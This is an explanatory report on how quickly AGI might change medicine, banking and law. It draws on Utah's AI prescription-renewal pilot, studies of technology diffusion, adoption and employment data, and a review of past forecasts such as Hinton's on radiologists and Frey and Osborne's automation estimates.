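Massenkoff and McCrory never saw Claude authorising repeat prescriptions, but in January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic does so. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes, high blood pressure and depression.

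The AI can renew a licensed clinician's prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new treatment or renew high-risk drugs. The patient uploads an identity document and a selfie and pays $4, according to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026). The AI then checks for reasons not to renew the drug and refers uncertain cases to a clinician. Doctors review its decisions for the first 250 patients, after which it is supposed to work more independently.

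In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For every 1,000 requests, that is 720 recommendations to renew, with doctors objecting to about 65 of them. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* cautions that the sample was small and that the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. Utah has started an independent review, which will need to establish how many of the objections concerned a real danger rather than something minor, such as a doctor preferring to see a recent blood test.

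Doctronic said at the launch that it had malpractice insurance covering the AI's decisions, much as a doctor's policy would. This gives an injured patient someone to claim against. But an insurer takes on far less risk with routine renewals than it would with an AI that diagnoses patients and starts treatments, so this policy is a poor guide to what wider cover would cost.

The state also agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to its contract. Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the clinicians in charge of medical licensing in Utah felt blindsided by the pilot.

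### Would greater intelligence remove the obstacles?

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to authorise most software that diagnoses or treats patients. The developer states what the software is for and provides evidence that it works. The FDA has authorised more than a thousand AI devices this way, most of them for reading medical images. The process suits software with one narrow purpose much better than a general model, which can answer any medical question and so has more uses than anyone can test. Software that only advises clinicians is often exempt if they can check the reasons for its advice, which gives developers an incentive to keep a doctor involved. The EU's AI Act will add its own duties for medical products. AGI could help a developer gather evidence faster, but the software would still need authorisation.

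Liability is also mainly a legal problem. A doctor who follows bad advice from AI can usually be sued, and one who ignores a correct warning might be sued too. If AI treats a patient by itself, a court has to decide whether the developer, the hospital or both should pay for a mistake. A more intelligent system would make fewer mistakes and should be cheaper to insure, but courts would still have to decide who is responsible for those that remain.

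Payment can take years to arrange even after a regulator approves a product. In 2018 the FDA authorised software that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the images, but the American billing code for the service took effect only in 2021. Hospitals paid per visit may also lose income if AI makes some visits unnecessary. AGI would not change what insurers agree to cover, but it could make some services cheap enough for patients to pay for directly, as they do in Utah.

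AGI would help more with medical records, since it could read scanned letters, spot contradictions and connect old computer systems. But it couldn't use a record that another hospital refuses to share, or a fact that nobody wrote down. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether Doctronic should have to see a patient's existing health record before it renews a prescription. Penda also found that timing matters. It first considered running AI Consult when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the treatment and found it awkward to change it.

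AGI without a body can't wash a patient, set a bone or perform surgery. It could speed up the design of robots, but hospitals would still have to test, buy and maintain them. It would help sooner by taking over paperwork, which would give nurses more time with patients.

More capable AI could worsen the loss of clinicians' skills. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The AI highlights adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Before the centres introduced it, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The study wasn't randomised, so differences between patients or heavier workloads may explain part of the fall.

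At Penda, by contrast, clinicians who used AI Consult seem to have learned from it. The share of their visits in which its first response was a red warning fell from 45% to 35%, though they may also have learned to write notes that avoided warnings. The effects may be different because AI Consult explains a problem after clinicians have made their own judgement, while the colonoscopy software shows doctors where to look. If AGI did most of the diagnosing, hospitals might have to schedule practice without it so that their doctors could still catch its mistakes and cope when it failed.

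### Drug discovery and the length of trials

People who expect AGI to transform medicine often have new drugs in mind, but AGI could speed up drug discovery and the delivery of care by very different amounts. An AI system can propose thousands of molecules in a day and predict which will attach to a target in the body. It can't yet predict reliably whether a molecule will help patients without harming them, so regulators require trials in people.

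Those trials usually have three phases. Phase 1 mainly tests safety and dosage in a small group, phase 2 checks for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 compares it with a placebo or the usual treatment in a larger group. AGI could recruit patients faster, choose better doses, write the reports and pick fewer drugs that fail. But a trial of whether a drug prevents heart attacks over two years would still have to follow patients for two years.

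Suppose AGI designs an excellent heart drug in January 2029, and that recruitment, manufacturing, analysis and the regulator's review then take no time. If patients take the drug for three months in phase 1, six months in phase 2 and two years in phase 3, approval can't come before October 2031. With realistic times for the other steps, it would come several years after the two-to-five-year window ends.

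Trials can be much faster when the outcome appears quickly. Pfizer and BioNTech first gave people their Covid-19 vaccine in April 2020 and received American emergency authorisation that December. The companies overlapped the trial phases and enrolled more than 40,000 volunteers in the main trial, and Covid was spreading so fast that a difference in infections between the vaccinated and placebo groups soon appeared. Regulators sometimes accept an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, and ask for proof of longer survival later. AGI might eventually simulate patients well enough to replace some trials, but regulators would first want to compare its predictions with results from real trials.

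The same limit applies to AI that cares for patients. The MASAI trial enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its results on interval cancers in January 2026, partly because those cancers take up to two years to appear. If researchers started an identical trial of an AGI mammogram reader in January 2029, they would publish in about October 2033.

### What could change by December 2031

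Paperwork is the part of healthcare most likely to change, since a hospital can adopt a writing tool without a trial of patient outcomes. AI "scribes" already listen to consultations and draft the notes, though they have saved little time so far. In a 2025 randomised trial of 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, one scribe cut the time spent on notes by about 10% and another made no clear difference. Longer administrative jobs are still too hard for AI agents. In an *InclusionMed* test of tasks such as requesting an insurer's approval for treatment, the best models completed only 25.3% of the cases. AGI could do most of this work, and hospitals could use it within months. If insurers used it too, longer disputes over claims would cancel out some of the saving.

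Triage and advice could also change within two to five years, because the public already uses chatbots without waiting for hospitals to adopt them. Wider use of tools like PreA would let specialists see more patients, and waiting times could fall measurably in places that are short of doctors. But better advice could also increase demand, if AI correctly tells more people that they need an appointment.

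Breast screening can change without AGI, especially in countries with national programmes that can act on the MASAI results. Most scans would probably be read by one radiologist instead of two. Removing both radiologists would be a much bigger step, and a health service would need new evidence to take it.

Autonomous treatment will probably remain limited to narrow tasks such as renewing prescriptions. An AI that could choose new drugs without a doctor would need permission, insurance and a record of safe use, even if it were more capable than any physician. Utah's special arrangements for AI companies last one to three years. A three-year state pilot of AGI doctors that began in January 2029 would end in January 2032, a month after the window closes.

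## How long does it take for a capable system to change a sector?

Banks wait for their supervisors, law firms for their clients and hospitals for trial results. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think powerful technologies usually face delays like these. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, even if the models improve very quickly. They still consider AI a powerful technology and compare it to electricity.

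### Four stages with different speeds

Narayanan and Kapoor divide progress into four stages:

1. Invention: researchers develop a new method, such as the large language model.
2. Innovation: companies build products with it.
3. Adoption: a person, team or firm decides to use a product.
4. Diffusion: use spreads through society, and firms, laws and habits change to suit it.

Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, use programming to illustrate the stages. Language models are the invention, and an AI code editor is the product. Early adopters make simple apps with the editor, and the last stage might be software tailored to each user.

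Turning a model into a product takes longest where mistakes have serious consequences. A chess program can become superhuman by playing against itself for a few hours, but developers of self-driving cars needed over two decades because they could extend their road tests only as fast as safety allowed. Reliability has also improved more slowly than accuracy. In a paper they co-wrote, Narayanan and Kapoor ask developers of AI agents to measure the two separately (described in Berkman Klein Center, 2026). Much of what staff at a bank or hospital know is unwritten, so developers may have to learn it again in each organisation.

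Generative AI has spread quickly, though people use it for little of their work. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used it, less than two years after the first mass-market product. Personal computers had reached only 20% after three years. But people used generative AI for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours, which would raise labour productivity by less than 1%. The working-hours figure is more than two years old and predates most AI agents.

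Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, gives another example of slow adoption. Almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. This example partly counts against their argument, because a product change removed the barrier in one day.

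In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect progress to be slowest where decisions have serious consequences. They reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts what will happen to a person, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. One reason for caution is the record of a hospital tool from the company Epic for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on doctors' own diagnoses.

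The sepsis tool is strong evidence that careful testing is needed, but the list of 50 uses is weaker evidence that safety concerns slow adoption by decades. Older methods may still be in use because newer ones are barely better at predicting people's behaviour.

### What factories did with electricity

Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example comes from the economist Paul David. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) tried to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity by comparing them with electric power in American factories. Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station in 1882. Around 1900, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, and only 3% of homes had electric light. The gains didn't show clearly in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after the station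 opened.

Much of the delay came from how factories were built. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried the power to every machine. Owners packed the machines around the shaft, often on several floors. Many first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor, because engineers could then arrange the machines in the order of production. Workers also needed new skills, and managers had to learn new ways of organising them.

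A hospital that gives every doctor a chatbot but keeps the same forms, appointments and referral rules is like an early electrified factory that replaced its steam engine with one large motor but kept the same layout. In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, David (2000) lists what such a technology needs, including equipment, skills, forms of organisation, property law and regulation, and says that putting all this in place typically takes "decades, rather than years".

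Electricity is only one case, and its adoption depended unusually heavily on replacing buildings. A factory owner with a sound building had good reason to wait until it wore out. A bank can replace software without changing its offices, so that part of the delay should be much shorter for AI. But David's list also includes regulation and law, and better software doesn't make legislatures act faster.

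### Why the statistics may look bad first

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) explains why a useful technology can seem to lower productivity at first. Firms have to spend time on training and redesign, and national accounts measure this investment poorly.

Suppose 100 bank employees process 100 loans a day. The bank moves ten of them to redesigning the process, and output falls to 90 loans a day. Measured productivity falls by 10%, because statisticians don't count the new process as output. If all 100 employees later process 130 loans a day, measured productivity rises by 44%, but part of that rise is the return on the earlier investment. On a graph, the dip and recovery look like the letter J.

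When Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted this hidden investment in computer hardware and software, their estimate of US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level. Their 2018 working paper, also titled *The Productivity J-Curve*, puts the gap at 11.3% at the end of 2004, so it was still growing decades after firms first bought computers.

Disappointing figures in 2026 therefore don't rule out large gains from AI later. They aren't evidence that those gains will come either, since the figures would also be disappointing if the gains were never going to come. Signs that firms are redesigning their work would be better evidence.

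### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

A simple formula shows why redesign matters so much. Suppose a job takes one unit of time, and AI makes a share *s* of it *k* times as fast. The rest takes as long as before, so the job now takes (1 − s) + s/k. The overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If AI makes 80% of a job ten times as fast, the whole job runs 1 / (0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6, times as fast. Even if AI does that 80% instantly, the whole job is only 5 times as fast, because the other 20% takes as long as before. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

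In this example, increasing the share of the work that AI can do helps more than making the AI faster. Making the AI ten times faster again, so that *k* is 100, raises the speed-up from 3.6 to 4.8. Keeping *k* at 10 but reorganising the work so that AI can do 95% of it raises it to 6.9. AGI would matter mostly because it could take on tasks that today's AI can't do, which would increase *s*. It couldn't shorten the time spent waiting for someone else. If a mortgage takes 40 days and the bank's own work takes ten of them, making that work ten times as fast still leaves 31 days.

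Software is the best test of this reasoning. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who appear not to use AI today probably use it privately. The increases below are for developers who had adopted all three kinds of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

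| Stage of the work | Increase with AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | About 17-fold |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |

More new apps appeared in app stores, but people's total use of newly launched apps did not rise in any of the four marketplaces studied. Either the extra apps were poor or customers had not found them yet.

Demirer and colleagues estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. This number describes how easily one can replace the other, and zero would mean that each is useless without more of the other, like left and right shoes. For a single stage in which both count equally, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

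output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *A* is what AI supplies and *H* is human effort, both starting at 1. If *A* rises to 2.8, output rises by 24%. If *A* becomes infinite, output rises by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption for illustration, but they show how close a firm can be to the limit of what faster coding alone can achieve. Further gains require AI to take over reviewing and releasing the software as well.

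The developers were not randomly assigned to use AI, and the study doesn't cover software that companies build for themselves. Demirer and colleagues also warn that the numbers may not carry over to other fields. Banking, law and medicine require more checks between a draft and a finished result than most software does, so the loss between those two stages could well be larger there.

### How far AI had spread by 2026

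The US Census Bureau asks a representative sample of businesses every two weeks whether they use AI. In November 2025 it widened the question from AI use in "producing goods or services" to AI use in any business function, and the share saying yes roughly doubled. Comparing figures from before and after that change will overstate the growth in AI use.

| Group of US firms | Share using AI | Date |
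|---|---|---|
| All firms | 19.8% | 3 May 2026 |
| Finance and insurance | 33.9% | 3 May 2026 |
| Healthcare | About 20% | Published April 2026 |
| Very large firms in finance, information and professional services | 50–60% | November 2025 to January 2026 |

The first two figures come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The share in finance had not changed significantly since December, although the best models improved a great deal in those months. *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (Garcia Luna, 2026) gives the healthcare figure and reports that healthcare's use of AI in its core work more than tripled between 2023 and 2025. Law has no separate figure. Nearly 40% of professional services firms use AI, but that group also includes accountants and consultants.

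The figures for very large firms come from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper. The paper also found that 57% of firms with AI used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. A bank that writes advertisements with AI counts as a user, even if its lending hasn't changed.

Firms seem to predict their own AI use well. At the start of 2025, about 9% said they would use AI within six months, and by the end of June the actual share was in line with that, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). In May 2026, about 39% of finance firms expected to be using AI within six months, a modest rise from the share already using it.

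McKinsey's annual survey gives much higher figures because it reaches many more large companies. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,719 people in May and June. Almost nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI somewhere. Among companies with revenue above $1 billion, 40% were using AI agents beyond the trial stage, up from 27% a year earlier. The share among smaller companies stayed at 22%.

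Yet only 37% of respondents to McKinsey's survey said AI had contributed at all to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as the year before. Eighty per cent said it had made them more productive. The bottleneck formula predicts this gap between individuals and companies, though people also tend to overestimate how much time a tool saves them. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, so the lack of growth in the profit figure is more believable than its encouraging results.

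### What has happened to jobs

Employers report very few job losses from AI so far. Garcia Luna finds that about 96% of firms using AI saw no effect on headcount over six months, and the rest were evenly split between increases and decreases. In the McKinsey survey, about twice as many people expected cuts in 2025 as reported them a year later. Even so, the share expecting cuts over the next year has risen from 32% to 39%.

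Payroll records for young workers are more worrying. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used data from ADP, a large American payroll company. They found that since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. Technology companies also cut back after 2022 for other reasons, such as higher interest rates. The economists compared workers within the same firms to allow for this, but such comparisons can't rule out every other explanation.

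In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys about chatbot use to official Danish data on pay and hours in 11 occupations exposed to AI. They found that the average effects on both were close to zero.

Both findings could be right. Denmark's labour market differs from America's, and an average over all workers can hide a fall among beginners. And an employer that doesn't replace a departing trainee may tell the Census Bureau that AI has had no effect. All this evidence concerns systems well short of AGI, so it is a better guide to how change begins than to how large it will be.

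### Could AGI spread faster?

*Lab vs. Life* contrasts *AI 2027*, in which progress happens mostly inside a laboratory, with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that each advance depends on feedback from real use. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a slow start doesn't prove that AI will keep following the path of past technologies. This is a fair point, because AGI might be able to redesign the factory around it, which a dynamo could not do. AGI could shorten the delay in four ways, each of which works less well where the law requires a licence.

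AGI could do the integration itself by reading a bank's old programs, writing the connections to new ones and testing them overnight. In an early sign of this, 32% of respondents to the McKinsey survey said their organisation had built software with coding agents instead of buying it. AGI could also interview staff to learn what nobody has written down. This could cut years from a large project, but a bank would still need to test the new system and a hospital would still need authorised software.

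A firm could hire an AGI system much as it hires a remote contractor, because the system could use email, video calls and ordinary office programs. This would avoid most of the redesign that took factories so long. Paralegals, credit analysts and medical secretaries don't need a licence to work under someone who has one, so AGI could start on such work within months. The time the licensed supervisor spends checking the work would then limit the gain, as checking did in the GDPval tests.

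New AI-based firms could change a sector by replacing existing ones. Such a lender or law firm would have no old systems or habits to change, but it would need a licence, capital and customers. Suppose one starts in January 2029 with 0.1% of its market. To reach 10% by the end of 2031, its share would have to more than quadruple every year. If its share tripled every year, which would still be extraordinary for a bank, it would reach 10% in early 2033. The sector could change faster than this if established firms copied the newcomer out of fear.

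Patients and clients already ask chatbots for advice. This direct use is the fastest way for AI to change a sector, because a better model reaches existing users on the day of its release. Direct use changes who gets advice, but it doesn't change who may prescribe a controlled drug, represent a client in court or hold deposits.

Governments can change licensing rules quickly when they want to. In March 2020 the American health programme Medicare relaxed its limits on video appointments within weeks of the Covid emergency. Its patients had about 840,000 remote visits in 2019 and 52.7 million in 2020. The technology had existed for years, and payment rules and habit had caused most of the delay. But those patients still saw licensed clinicians, and letting AI treat patients alone would be a much larger legal change.

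In response to the argument that change will be fast, Narayanan and Kapoor say that the most important limits lie outside the AI system, so improving its design can't remove them. They acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. METR's findings at Anthropic make that concession more important than it was in 2025.

### A reasoned range for the delay

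No study measures how long AGI would take to change a sector. The ranges below are inferences from the evidence above and the obstacles in each sector. They are counted from the day AGI first exists.

| Kind of change | Likely delay | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Advice that people get directly | Under 2 years | No institution has to adopt anything |
| Office work under a licensed person | 1–3 years | Firms must test the system and connect it to their records |
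| Staffing | 2–5 years | Firms reduce hiring before they cut existing jobs |
| Prices and waiting times | 3–8 years | Competition and the remaining human steps |
| Decisions without a licensed person | 5–15 years or more | New laws, trials and insurance |

The spread of generative AI supports the shorter ranges. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and about three years later more than half of the largest finance firms used AI for something. Job cuts were still rare, but some of that delay came from AI that could do only part of the work, not from slow institutions, and AGI would remove that source of delay. Factory electrification supports longer ranges, though much of its delay came from buildings and machinery that office work doesn't need. An opinion piece in Observer estimates that even today's AI would need more than a decade to spread through institutions, but it gives no method.

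Healthcare is probably near the slow end of each range, because much of its work is physical and its most important results take years to appear. Banks' back offices and law firms' document work are near the fast end. A serious accident could lengthen any of these delays, and a staff shortage or a price war could shorten them.

On these estimates, AGI would have to arrive by December 2029 at the latest to change staffing by December 2031.

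## How have earlier predictions of this kind turned out?

Earlier predictions about AI and the professions should be judged separately on what AI would be able to do and on how many people employers would still need, because forecasters have often been right about one and wrong about the other.

### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though The New Republic quotes him adding that it might take ten. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, distinguishes Hinton's prediction about what software would be able to do from his advice, which followed only if radiologists did little except read scans.

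The ten years ended in 2026, and his prediction about software was partly right. Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, describes CheXNet, a 2017 model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Later products beat radiologists in tests for hundreds of diseases. But most of these models detect only one condition in one type of image, and one wrongly flags surgical staples as bleeding. Accuracy can also drop by up to 20 percentage points when a model is used at a hospital whose scans it wasn't trained on.

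His advice was wrong. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years. Their average pay rose 9% in a year to $571,000 in 2025, and employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs in May 2026. Hospitals have plenty of AI software to buy. Of the 1,357 AI medical devices with FDA approval, 1,041 are for radiology, according to *This job has become the ultimate case study* (Eadicicco, 2026). Yet fewer than half of radiologists (48%) used AI at all, according to a 2024 estimate cited by Mousa.

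Radiologists stayed in work partly because Medicare pays for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, and malpractice insurers often refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone. Demand for scans also grew. When hospitals replaced film with digital images, radiologists at Vancouver General Hospital became 98% more productive at reading CT scans within a year. No radiologists lost their jobs, and between 2000 and 2008 the number of scans per insured American rose by 60%.

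Radiologists also do much besides reading scans, which took up only 36% of their time in a 2012 study at three hospitals. If AI did all the reading instantly, each radiologist could handle about 1.56 times as many cases (1 / 0.64). Caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, and at that rate demand would take about 14 years to absorb the extra capacity. Hospitals would need fewer radiologists in the meantime, so radiologists' other tasks protect their jobs less than people often claim. Those tasks offer even less protection to radiologists who work from home and read scans nearly all day.

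Hinton has since said he was speaking only about image analysis. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* reports that he still thinks he was right about the direction, with AI making radiologists more efficient and accurate. At the Mayo Clinic, one tool saves a radiologist 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025).

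The advice may have done some harm. A trainee doctor writing in The New Republic knows people who chose other careers because of such predictions. Radiology training in the United States takes five or six years after medical school, so anyone the advice put off in the late 2010s would be missing from the workforce about now, during a shortage.

### Cash machines and bank tellers

American banks began installing cash machines around 1970, and many people expected the machines to replace tellers. That prediction has no single author or deadline. The economist James Bessen made its failure famous in *Learning by Doing* (2015). He found that an average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 but only 13 in 2004. Branches had become cheaper to run, so banks increased the number in cities by 43%. For every 100 urban branches with 2,000 tellers in 1988, there were 143 with about 1,860 in 2004. The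 new branches offset most of the reduction in tellers at each branch, and the number of tellers in the country did not fall.

Bank teller jobs later fell sharply, from roughly 600,000 in the late 2000s to about 350,000 in 2023, though people often leave this out of the story. Customers can now pay bills and deposit cheques by phone, so they visit less often and banks have closed branches. People who expected cash machines to bring about this decline were decades too early and wrong about the cause. Cash machines took over one task in the branch, but phones gave customers less reason to go there. AI that people consult directly, without going through a bank or law firm, resembles the phone more than the cash machine.

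### Frey and Osborne's 47%

*The Future of Employment*, a 2013 paper by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford, estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Frey and Osborne first worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to judge whether each of 70 occupations could be fully automated. They then trained a statistical model on those judgments and nine features of each occupation, such as how much originality, persuasion or manual dexterity it required. They used the model to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated, and counted jobs in occupations above 70% as high risk.

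"The Future of Employment", a 2013 paper by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. It put the probability of automation at 98% for loan officers and tellers, 94% for paralegals, 3.5% for lawyers and 0.4% for physicians. Teller jobs did decline, but the number of paralegals rose from about 277,000 in 2012 to about 366,000 in 2023. Many people read the 47% as a forecast of job losses, and as a forecast it was far too high for the first decade. The second decade doesn't end until 2033.

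Frey and Osborne were estimating which jobs computers could do, and did not try to predict how many employers would automate. Even as a forecast of capability, their work has a mixed record. They were too optimistic about how soon software could do a paralegal's whole job, and did not foresee how much language models would be able to help with a lawyer's. Such estimates also depend heavily on the method. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn, writing for the OECD, looked at the tasks of individual workers instead of whole occupations and put only 9% of American jobs at high risk.

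### Watson for Oncology and the "robot lawyer"

IBM's Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and IBM soon promised that it would help doctors choose cancer treatments. In October 2013 the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas announced that it was using Watson in its mission to eradicate cancer. University auditors later found that the centre had spent $62 million on the project without using the system to treat patients.

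Watson for Oncology, a separate product that IBM developed with the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, did reach hospitals in several countries. In 2018 the medical news site STAT reported that IBM's internal documents described unsafe and incorrect recommendations from the system. Doctors had trained it largely on invented patients, so it learned which treatments those doctors preferred, with little evidence of which worked best. IBM sold much of its health business in 2022. The company's promises were premature about both the technology and the medical profession, and the technology's weakness alone was enough to make the product fail.

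DoNotPay, an American company, sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer" and promised to replace a $200 billion legal industry. In September 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission charged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer and had hired no lawyers to check its legal work. DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. The final order requires the company to pay $193,000 and notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It also bars the company from advertising, without evidence, that its service performs as well as a real lawyer (FTC, 2025).

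The order is therefore better evidence that DoNotPay hadn't tested its product than that its advice was bad. By October 2025 AI was beating lawyers on basic research questions, so some of what the company advertised was only a few years early. But large law firms were still growing.

### Forecasts of what AI would be able to do

For decades, forecasts about AI's abilities were too optimistic. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person could. Recent forecasters have more often underestimated AI's abilities.

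Todd, who found superforecasters much too cautious, also scored his own forecasts. He is a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and had expected faster progress than most of its members, but in his two clear misses he still expected progress to be slower than it was. The institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Todd thinks his early forecasts were too low mainly because he didn't know whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so he chose numbers between the old trend and the new one.

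Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives a more balanced picture. It scores a survey of 421 people, most of them early in their AI careers. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) grades forecasts from people who expected very fast progress.

| Measure | Forecaster | Forecast | Result | Verdict |
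|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | Todd | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 | Too slow |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) | Todd | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 | Too slow |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters | 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 | Too slow |
| Solving a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers | About 2054 | Apparently September 2026 | Too slow |
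| Cybench (computer security) | Epoch AI's respondents | 62% by end of 2025 | 82% | Too slow |
| FrontierMath | Epoch AI's respondents | 40% by end of 2025 | 40.7% | About right |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | Epoch AI's respondents | 88% by end of 2025 | 80.9% | Too fast |
| SWE-bench Verified | AI 2027 | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Too fast |

Todd finds that things company leaders predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months, or one to three times as long. If the same were true of Hassabis's forecast of two to three years, AGI as he defines it would arrive between October 2028 and October 2035. That range is only illustrative, because forecasts for the next few months may go wrong for different reasons from forecasts for the next few years.

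The AI 2027 team found that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, so a step that took a year in the scenario would take about 18 months. Most of their descriptive predictions, such as impressive but unreliable agents, were on schedule. Todd more recently put the pace at 70–90% of the scenario's. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the team accepted a lower chance of being right in exchange for more detail. It is therefore fairer to judge the scenario on its overall pace than on each event.

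The 65% also depends on how the team weighted the 15 predictions. A simple average gives 75%, but seven of the predictions concern computing power, so the team averaged by category instead. The time-horizon prediction has two scores. Progress was 4% faster than the central path in the team's original model but a third slower than the line on their published graph, which contained an error. Todd and the AI 2027 team also scored their own predictions, though both published the ones they got wrong.

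### Is there really a pattern?

Hanania argues in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI have been right, but that the predicted transformation of the world has yet to appear. The cases above broadly fit this pattern, but there are several reasons not to treat it as a rule.

Famous predictions are a biased sample. People still discuss Hinton's because it was bold and failed, and few would remember a correct forecast that radiology would change slowly. Todd points out that he and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. The people who expected professions to change too fast were therefore mainly prominent technologists and companies selling products. Broader evidence still supports caution about predictions of job losses. Bessen found that, of the roughly 270 occupations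 in the 1950 US census, only elevator operator had disappeared mainly because of automation, though far more may have shrunk.

Overconfident forecasts of AI capabilities are also easy to find. *2025 in AI predictions* lists Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, and a forecast that gave a 60% chance of an OpenAI model solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. Neither happened, though AI may have solved such a problem less than a year later. Most of the forecasts judged too slow also concern tests with checkable answers, but Naam finds that the AI 2027 scenario greatly overstated AI's ability to complete research tasks inside OpenAI.

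Adoption has sometimes outpaced forecasts. Even the enthusiasts who responded to Epoch AI's survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of only $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Observer argues that job effects also came earlier than in *AI 2027*, where they begin in late 2026. Its main evidence is that unemployment among recent American graduates was 5.7% at the end of 2025, above the overall rate of 4.4%, but a weak market for new hires could have other causes.

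Some forecasts can't be scored yet. Ajeya Cotra's influential 2020 report put AGI around the 2050s, which Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* considers about 20 years too late. That may well be right, but it can't be confirmed until AGI arrives. Suleyman's forecast for office work isn't due until August 2027. A forecaster's accuracy on recent benchmarks is also little help in choosing between AGI dates. Among Epoch AI's respondents, those who expected machines to surpass people by 2030 predicted the 2025 benchmarks no better than those who expected it later.

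### Are narrow tools a fair precedent?

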